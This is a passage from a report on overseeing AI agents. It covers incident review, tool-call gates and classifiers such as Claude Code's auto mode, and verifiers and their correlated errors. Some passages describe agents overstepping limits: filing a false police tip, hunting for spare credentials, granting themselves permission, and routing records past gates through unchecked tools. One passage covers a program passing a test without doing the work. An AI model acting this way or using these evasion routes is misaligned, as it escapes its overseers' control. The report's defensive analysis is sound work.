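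Anthropic could reconstruct the case afterwards, so enough of a record existed, and the failure was in review. The two months include the time until someone noticed the tip and the time from then until Anthropic told the police. A company should measure these separately, because better scanning shortens only the first and faster notification shortens only the second.

A single delay is also weak evidence of how well review works overall. Undiscovered incidents have no detection time, so an average over known incidents makes review look faster than it is. Nor can we calculate a detection rate from the number of known incidents, because nobody knows how many others there were. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone finding the next incident quickly.

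### Who may see the record

The police could not have reviewed Anthropic's logs themselves. An airline that rents an agent may likewise be unable to review what it did if the vendor keeps the prompts and traces. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organizations using agents insist on audit rights, including access to records relevant to an incident, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. They argue that users who lack the time, authority and information to supervise an agent become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

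Outside reviewers of AI developers gained wider access in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact or veto their review, though it made no redactions. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

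Under the approach METR set out the same month, a company may still redact non-public information, but METR can disclose whether the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used these terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so readers can see where the two disagreed. However, METR is not entirely separate from the companies it assesses, because they provide it with model access and computing credits.

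*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends making such access continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that assessors examine how developers monitor their internal agents and what permissions those agents have. A quarterly report could still arrive three months after an incident, so faster review has to come from the developer.

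Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but an airline's cancellation agent probably wouldn't count. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed that year postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 12 sets no deadline for reviewing a log and doesn't require signed entries, so a company could comply and still take two months to notice a false police tip.

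### Planting known faults

To measure detection, testers need to know how many faults there are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. The airline could create 50 test bookings, have the agent's account cancel them against policy, and mix the records with thousands of ordinary ones without telling the reviewers. Some of the planted actions should have missing or altered log entries, to test the recording as well as the reviewing. Testers can use the ordinary records to measure the false alarm rate.

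Suppose reviewers find 20 of the 50 faults within a day, 35 within a week and 40 within a month. The airline can claim 80% detection within 30 days, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Counting all 50 faults, the median time to detection is between a day and a week. Leaving out the ten that nobody found would make the reviewers look faster. Even if they had found all 50, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

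Experts can also test a monitoring system by attacking it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers can fix the vulnerabilities that such tests find, but the tests don't measure the share of ordinary errors that reviewers miss.

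The planted faults also have to resemble the ones that reviewers are likely to overlook. Examples include a correct answer reached by a wrong method, like the fruit-fly average, and a single form submitted to an outside website during an otherwise ordinary run. Obvious faults, such as fifty refunds of a million dollars each, would test very little.

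## Control: blocking an action before it takes effect

An audit, however good, detects a wrongful refund only after the airline has paid it. A gate can block the refund beforehand if the call goes through the gate and the gate correctly identifies it as wrongful. Computer security has had a standard for such mechanisms since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers.

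### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It permits an attempt only if it is on a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson requires the hardware and software that do the checking to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely.

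Anderson reasoned that if some programs can skip the check, security depends on those programs too, and they have to meet the same requirements. One system that failed was a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check when it did work for a program, such as input and output. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely, and testers had already broken into it.

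Agent gates often miss actions they should check, because a gate on tool calls covers only the tools that someone has connected to it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for an agent that plans medical evacuations and must keep casualty records away from unauthorized partners. The researchers later found that three tools, for creating, copying and summarizing records, bypassed the check on where a record may go. The rules were correct, but an agent could get around them by copying a record to a forbidden computer instead of sending it. The researchers then added a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can place one, and passes only if the gate refuses every attempt. An airline would need a similar test for every tool that can cancel a booking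 or pay out money.

Coding agents are harder to cover because a single tool for running commands can do almost anything. As *Kairos* (2026) points out, a gate on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. A command to run a Python script reveals little about what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks what a command does to the computer. The system runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all of them.

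In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because it marked the report as sensitive when the inventory was copied into it. A rule that checked only the text of the command would treat both uploads alike.

This method errs on the side of blocking. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them, even if no data passed. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it had false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%, and it blocked every attack in its scope. That scope excludes attacks through systems it cannot trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, so the result does not measure how often Tether would miss harmful actions of all kinds.

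A tamper-proof gate has to protect the facts it relies on as well as its own code. The evacuation agent could call the tool that grants permission to release a record, so it granted itself permission and released the record. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by logging who issued each permission and ignoring any that came from the agent.

Rule-based gates come closest to being small enough to check completely. The airline gates by Reddy and colleagues are short Python functions that a reviewer can read in minutes. Tether and *Agenra* (2026) implement the core of the gate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The proofs don't cover the operating system, tracing software or network proxy that Tether depends on. *Agenra* also states that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. A gate that relies on a language model cannot meet this size requirement,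 because nobody can test a model's responses completely, but it may catch problems that nobody could write a rule for.

### Rules that a program can check

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a model reconsider the step. In tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household robots, about 96% of the rules' flags were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

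A fixed policy has to be broad enough for every task the agent might do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the policy to each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. If the list says to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a language model proposes a wider policy that permits those calls. A solver, a program that reasons about logical constraints, then compares the two policies. If the new policy permits anything the old one blocked, someone has to approve it. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In one set of tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

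The language model can therefore make a mistake without quietly giving the agent more power. But the approver can still approve the wrong thing, and the original policy can be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often make errors when writing them by hand.

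Rules also need facts that a program can look up. A booking system records the cabin and the time of purchase, but whether insurance covers a customer's reason for cancelling depends partly on what the customer says. A rule that examines one call at a time can also miss a violation spread over several calls. In the evacuation scenario, an aircraft is allowed to carry a protective medical marking, to carry ammunition, and to cross the front line, but not to do all three together. The five $1,000 payments in Forrester's example get through for the same reason.

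Kekatos and colleagues compared a gate that checks each call in isolation with one that also tracks earlier events, locations and the content of documents. The first gate missed six of nine planned violations and refused three of nine legitimate runs. The second made no errors on either set. However, the researchers designed the violations themselves, and with only nine cases the true miss rate could be as high as 30%.

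In 400 simulated missions with a planner that didn't know the rules, the gate cut the share of missions with a violation from 77% to zero. The share in which the planner delivered the casualty's record also fell, from 100% to 85%. In the missions where it failed to deliver the record, the planner could not reach any permitted destination, so it could have finished only by breaking the rules. A drop in completed tasks is the correct result in such cases.

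### Four gates on an airline benchmark

Reddy and colleagues, in contrast, found that gates raised the number of completed tasks. In the airline part of τ²-bench, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, like the wrongful cancellation. To prevent such failures, they wrote four gates, which block cancellations that the fare rules forbid, baggage changes that break the allowance rules, any change to the number of passengers, and writes to a record that the agent has not read during the session. GPT-4o mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task.

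| Tasks | Without gates | With gates | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, five runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| All 50, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| The 26 where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 (6.9 to 33.1) |
| The 24 where no gate fired | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 (−5.0 to 14.2) |

The replication makes it unlikely that the overall gain was luck. The agent also became more consistent, with pass^5 rising from 8.0% to 26.0%. The last two rows split the original five-run experiment by whether any gate blocked a call. On tasks where no gate blocked a call, the gates had no effect on the agent, so the 5-point rise is probably chance. If chance also added 5 points on the other 26 tasks, the gates would account for about 14 of the 19 points gained there.

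Two other benchmarks served as controls. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already reject most forbidden calls, so gates should add little. On eight retail tasks, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference within chance variation. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), bad calls generally return errors. A gate there never fired in 200 entries, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. These results fit the explanation that gates help when a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden action without an error, though the BFCL result is weak evidence because the gate never fired.

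The cancellation gate had a precision of 100% and the baggage gate only 5%. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain, but their removal test supports this only weakly. They removed each of five candidate gates in turn. Removing the cancellation gate lowered average success by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. These differences are small, given that results on tasks where no gate fired moved the overall score by 2.4 points.

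With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for the gain ran from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has replicated the result. The gates also did some harm. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks where gates fired, and in one task GPT-4o mini kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. The clearest success was on a task where the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate solved it in 16 of 16 attempts and agents without it in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's statements.

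It isn't clear how much of the gain came from blocking. A gate also gives the reason for its refusal, so an agent told why a ticket is not refundable is reminded of a rule it missed. The study did not test a gate that gives no reason, or a prompt that stresses the same rules. The information in a refusal can make a large difference. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) found this with other models and database tasks. When a guard reported only that a record had changed, and let models read a possibly outdated copy, they retried the unsafe write 48.2% of the time. When it reported the failed condition and the current value, they retried it 1.6% of the time.

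The evidence supports a capability claim about GPT-4o mini with these gates, in one domain. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy but tested them on the same 50 tasks. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and it was 30.0 points on eight tasks picked because they had many failures of this kind. The evidence for an oversight claim is narrower. If it runs correctly, the cancellation gate will stop any cancellation that its rule forbids, but nobody measured how many other violations got through.

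### Auto mode: a classifier that judges intent

Whether to block a coding agent's action often depends on what the user wanted, whereas a fare rule applies the same way to everyone who asks for a refund. Deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, is fine if the user asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. Other agents searched for spare credentials after a login error, or tried to cancel a job because its name resembled that of the job the user meant.

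Claude Code can ask the user before each risky step, but users accept 93% of these requests and gradually stop paying attention to them. Auto mode hands the approvals to a language model instead. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates its launch to March 24, 2026. As Anthropic described it then, every action passes through up to three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without further checks, as do narrow actions that the user has chosen to allow.
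- The agent may edit files inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review and undo the edits.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

Most actions therefore never reach the classifier. By Anderson's reasoning, the lists of exempt actions become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny. Auto mode ignores some permissions that users may have granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions is incomplete.

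The classifier, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding whether to block the action. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second rarely runs.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's own messages and the results of its tools. The agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. Tool results can contain text from websites and files, including planted instructions. The classifier performed worse on overreach when Anthropic included this material. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked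 actions the user had plainly requested. Without tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate, real overreach | Miss rate, synthetic data leaks |
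|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which could well be harder to catch. The false alarm rate may be higher at other companies. Anthropic says that by default the classifier treats only the working folder and the servers linked to the current repository as trusted, so it blocks routine uploads to a company's other systems until someone adds those systems to the settings.

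In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The company recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip permission checks altogether, and warns that it does not replace careful human review on critical systems. It tested auto mode again in August 2026 and also tested human approvers.

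*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a command's requests to the operating system, applies fixed rules where it has them and uses a language model to decide the rest. It caches the model's decisions until the run ends, and an approval can extend to everything in a folder. This saves time, but one mistaken approval could expose the whole folder.

### Why most blocked actions may be harmless

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but precision falls when bad actions are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cancellations. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the actions that auto mode checks is dangerous. Anthropic has not published this figure, so it is only an assumption. Out of 100,000 checked actions, the March error rates would then give these results:

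| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Precision is 83 of 483, or about 17%, so roughly five of every six blocked actions are harmless. In general, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate,

precision = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f].

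With the same error rates, precision would be 68% if 1 in 100 actions were dangerous and 2% if 1 in 10,000 were. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that this problem limits software that detects computer break-ins. Because break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines whether an alarm can be trusted.

Here too, catching every dangerous action would raise the classifier's precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 29%. Uncertainty about the miss rate matters more for safety than for precision, since between 9 and 30 of the 100 dangerous actions could get through.

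By the same calculation, the first stage alone would stop about 93 dangerous actions instead of 83, but it would also block nearly 8,500 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 1%. The second stage is useful because it lets through about 8,100 of those harmless actions.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal and can look for a safer way to do the same thing, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. If a company sent every blocked action to a person, that person would spend most of their time approving harmless requests, which would cause the same fatigue that auto mode was supposed to relieve.

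### Failing open or closed

A gate also needs a default for calls that match no rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a system refuses whatever nobody has allowed. Progent follows this recommendation and blocks unmatched calls, while Tether and AgentSpec let them through. A forgotten rule in Progent stops legitimate work, and someone will probably complain, but in the other two systems it lets a harmful action through, possibly without anyone noticing.

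A gate can also crash or fail to reach its data, in which case it either lets calls through (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed). Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that a bug would not block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success, but it weakens the guarantee. If a gate crashes on 1% of forbidden calls and fails open, its miss rate is at least 1%, however good its rules are. Crashes may also be more common on unusual bookings, which are the most likely to need checking.

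Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a session set to start in auto mode starts in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

Whether a gate should fail open or fail closed depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A gate on commands that delete a production database should fail closed, because a delay does little harm by comparison. The choice is less clear for an airline. If its booking system goes down for an hour and the gate refuses every cancellation, some customers could miss the 24-hour window for a refund. The airline could queue those requests for its staff, record when each was made, and apply the rules when the system recovers.

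*Kairos* holds an action's effects in a staging area until it can validate them, and then either releases or discards them. The system has to notify the agent when it discards an effect, or the agent will carry on as if the action had succeeded. Holding works well for an outgoing email, but not when the agent needs an immediate reply from an outside service to continue.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

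Even a working gate can check an action against data from the wrong moment. Suppose an agent reads a booking, spends a few seconds composing its next step and then tries to cancel. In those seconds, a colleague may have added a note to the booking, which doesn't affect the cancellation, or the customer may have boarded the flight, which makes the cancellation wrong. A gate that blocks whenever anything has changed will stop the cancellation in both cases.

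Zheng and colleagues measured this with 16 kinds of operation on a real database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. Between the agent's read and its write, another program changed the data, sometimes in a way that made the write unsafe and sometimes harmlessly. They compared three guards:

| Guard | Blocks when | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Anything in the database has changed | 100% |
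| Version | The record itself has changed | 80% |
| Predicate | A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% |

No guard let an unsafe write through in these tests, but the share of all attempts that ended safely and successfully was 29% with the epoch guard, 38% with the version guard and 74% with the predicate guard. The predicate guard is therefore the best choice if someone has listed every condition that matters. In a further test with five hazards that the rules didn't mention, such as an expired approval, the predicate guard missed all five. The other two guards blocked three of them because the record had changed, and missed the two in which the change was in another table. Cruder guards can therefore catch some hazards that nobody thought to write down, but they also raise many false alarms.

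The version guard's reliability also depends on where it gets the version number. When it used the number that the model wrote in its request, it let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of cases. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown, and some of these happened to match the record's new version. When the software instead recorded the number at the time of the read, no unsafe writes got through.

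Finally, the check and the write have to happen together. When the researchers checked the conditions in one step, wrote in the next, and forced a change in between, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, the figure never exceeded 0.2%, because the gap between the steps was so short. An airline gate that runs before the cancellation tool has a similar gap. The airline could close it by repeating the fare check inside the database transaction that cancels the booking, and locking the relevant records until the transaction is complete.

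## Verification: judging whether the work is right

A gate can confirm that a customer qualifies for a refund and still let the agent pay the wrong amount, if nobody wrote a rule about amounts. To catch that error, a verifier has to judge the work itself against some standard. The table lists six kinds of verifier, ordered from the firmest grounds for judging the work to the weakest.

| Verifier | What its approval establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
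|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Recomputation | A second calculation gives the same answer | A wrong formula or input that both calculations use |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | All other cases, and whether the tests expect the right results |
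| Comparison with records | The result matches the stored data or the log | Whether the records are correct and current |
| A second model's opinion | Another model found no error | Errors that this model cannot recognize |
| A person's opinion | A person found no error | Whatever the person had no time, information or expertise to notice |

### From proofs to opinions

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI agent wrote it. People still have to read the statement it proves. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that put every definition and main result into one file of 170 lines, less than 1% of the whole. A reader who checks those lines, and trusts Lean and its standard library, doesn't need to read the rest.

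According to *FaithSieve* (2026), translating a statement into formal language may drop an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion. Lean's conventions can cause other errors. *ProofVMM* (2026) notes that Lean gives division by zero a default value instead of reporting an error, so a theorem can be true for a reason its author did not intend. The same audit examined a contribution with 21 machine-checked theorems. All were valid, but none supplied what the main result needed, and that result remained unproved.

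*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses an ordinary program to determine whether a theorem has a complete proof, and a language model to judge whether the theorem's statement matches the one in the paper. The model may get the match wrong, but it cannot make an unproved theorem count as proved.

Sometimes the original problem is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI first solved one version of a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though possibly not the version he meant. Participants in an online forum worked out which version was the real problem, and AI then solved that too.

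Recomputation helps catch arithmetic errors. The airline could have a second program calculate each refund from the fare and the cancellation fee. But if both programs use last year's fee, both will produce the same wrong amount.

Test suites can reject good work as well as accept bad work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers of a benchmark where coding agents rebuild old software. In 24 cases, the verifier rejected correct work. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. The most serious defect was in a fluid dynamics task, where a 134-line program got full marks without simulating any fluid. It evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported a fixed value of zero for one check.

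Models also write tests, often badly. *Veritas* (2026) had seven ordinary agent harnesses write verifiers for 33 command-line tasks. The verifiers accepted only 30% to 42% of the reference solutions, partly because some verifiers gave no verdict. They rejected 63% to 91% of solutions that the researchers had cut short or corrupted. An agent judged by such tests would often have to redo work that was already right.

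Checking work against records suits agents because much of what they do leaves traces. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 100 personal-assistant tasks, with human verdicts on 2,586 separate requirements. In one task, the agent said it had updated a spending report, but no one could have told from its reply that the report's Amazon total was wrong. The report gave $1,147, while the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48.

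All the verifiers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison shows how much evidence and method matter. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision with the share of failures found and equals 1 for a perfect verifier. A verifier that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. Two that examined the final state of the files and accounts scored 0.92, and the researchers' own, which also searched the log, scored 0.96. Another verifier had access to both the state and the log but scored only 0.52. The researchers' verifier confirmed each claim against its source before relying on it. It found 97% of the unmet requirements and cost about $3 per task.

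Fixed code is sometimes no more reliable than a model at reading records. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared coded checks with two model judges on 97 calls handled by a voice agent. The code and the models almost always agreed about which tools the agent had used and what those tools had done. The code misread some postal codes when the evidence was speech. The models made different mistakes, such as overlooking that the agent had switched something off and then on again.

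A person's opinion is weak evidence that a long calculation is right, but only people can decide whether the task was the right one to set. They may also catch problems that a formal check doesn't cover. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model screened 700 supposedly open Erdős conjectures and human experts evaluated the results. The experts judged that 13 had been answered, but eight of those answers were already in the literature. A proof checker would have accepted a correct proof of any of those eight without detecting that the result was already known.

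### When checking is easier than doing

Verification is useful largely because judging an answer sometimes takes less skill than producing it. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model can check work and how well it can produce it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this gap to search. Someone solving a Sudoku may have to try many combinations, while a checker looks at one finished grid. Anyone with a checker could in principle solve the puzzle by proposing grids until one passed, so the gap is the work this search takes. Whether a clever method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

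Checking is much easier than doing the work for some tasks and hardly easier for others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with questions of scientific or everyday knowledge, because a checker who doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging it. Checking the airline's cancellation decision is also hardly easier than making it, because the verifier needs the same policy and booking data as the agent. A coded gate is still useful there because it applies the rules without slips.

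In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and this gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers declined faster than the ability to recognize them, so the gap reopened.

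A model can also be better at giving the right answer than at judging whether an answer is right. When Davidson and colleagues changed each fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. If an airline changes its baggage allowance, a model retrained on the new figure might quote it correctly and still approve another agent's use of the old one. Open-ended work is also hard to check for omissions. To confirm that a market analysis left out nothing important, a reviewer may have to redo most of the research.

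### Stronger agents make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how a verifier's performance depends on the model it checks. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each one generate answers and verify all the models' answers. The problems covered mathematics (2,347), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning (901). Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged a sample of eight answers, half of them wrong where possible, without an answer key.

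Verifiers missed a larger share of the errors made by stronger generators. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, it included only problems on which every generator had made at least one error. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

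This example may exaggerate the effect, because both Qwen models come from the same company and may share weaknesses. But the decline appeared with nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects.

The earlier example of 1,000 tasks assumed that the layer worked equally well on both agents. With these miss rates, the verifier would let through 96 of the first agent's 300 errors (32%) and 161 of the better agent's 194 (83%). A company that upgraded its agent but kept its verifier could therefore deliver more wrong results than before.

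On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but their rate of catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

A better verifier helps only in some cases. Models that were good at solving problems were generally good at checking them, and the relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, verification accuracy leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard reasoning problems the verifiers did worse than guessing. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o brought little benefit when the generator was strong. These percentages may not apply to current agents, because all of these models are well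 behind the leading ones of 2026 and the tasks were questions with short answers. A company should still measure its verifier again whenever it changes its agent.

### Checking by the same model, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues studied whether a verifier's relationship to the model it checks matters. They evaluated 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models checking their own answers, those of other models in their family, or those of models from other families. They treated a base model and its further-trained version as separate families.

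They measured the benefit by "verifier gain":

gain = P(right | accepted) − P(right).

For the layer in the 1,000-task example, the gain is 91% − 70%, or about 21 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects at random has a gain of zero. The measure predicted how much accuracy rose when a model retried until the verifier accepted an answer.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. Self-checking may add little because some models already check their work as they answer, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Qwen3 models did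 this in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Model families are only a rough guide to similarity, so Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the models' solutions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

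If one verifier misses too much, a company may add a second and require both to approve. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula. If the checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

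Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad results, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a bad result is 0.10 × 0.10 + ρ√(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Both miss | Bad results let through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (same errors) | 10% | 100 |

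A fairly weak correlation of 0.25 between the two checkers' misses more than triples the number of bad results that get through. In the worst case, the second checker catches nothing the first one missed. It can still do harm, because either checker can reject good work. If each has a false alarm rate of 5% and their false alarms are independent, together they reject 9.75% of good results.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different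 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. When they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, the mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. Similarity also affected how models judged each other's answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers (41% against 51%).

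Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

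k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more such judges could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Human annotators shared fewer errors, and Kohli estimates their effective number at between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets.

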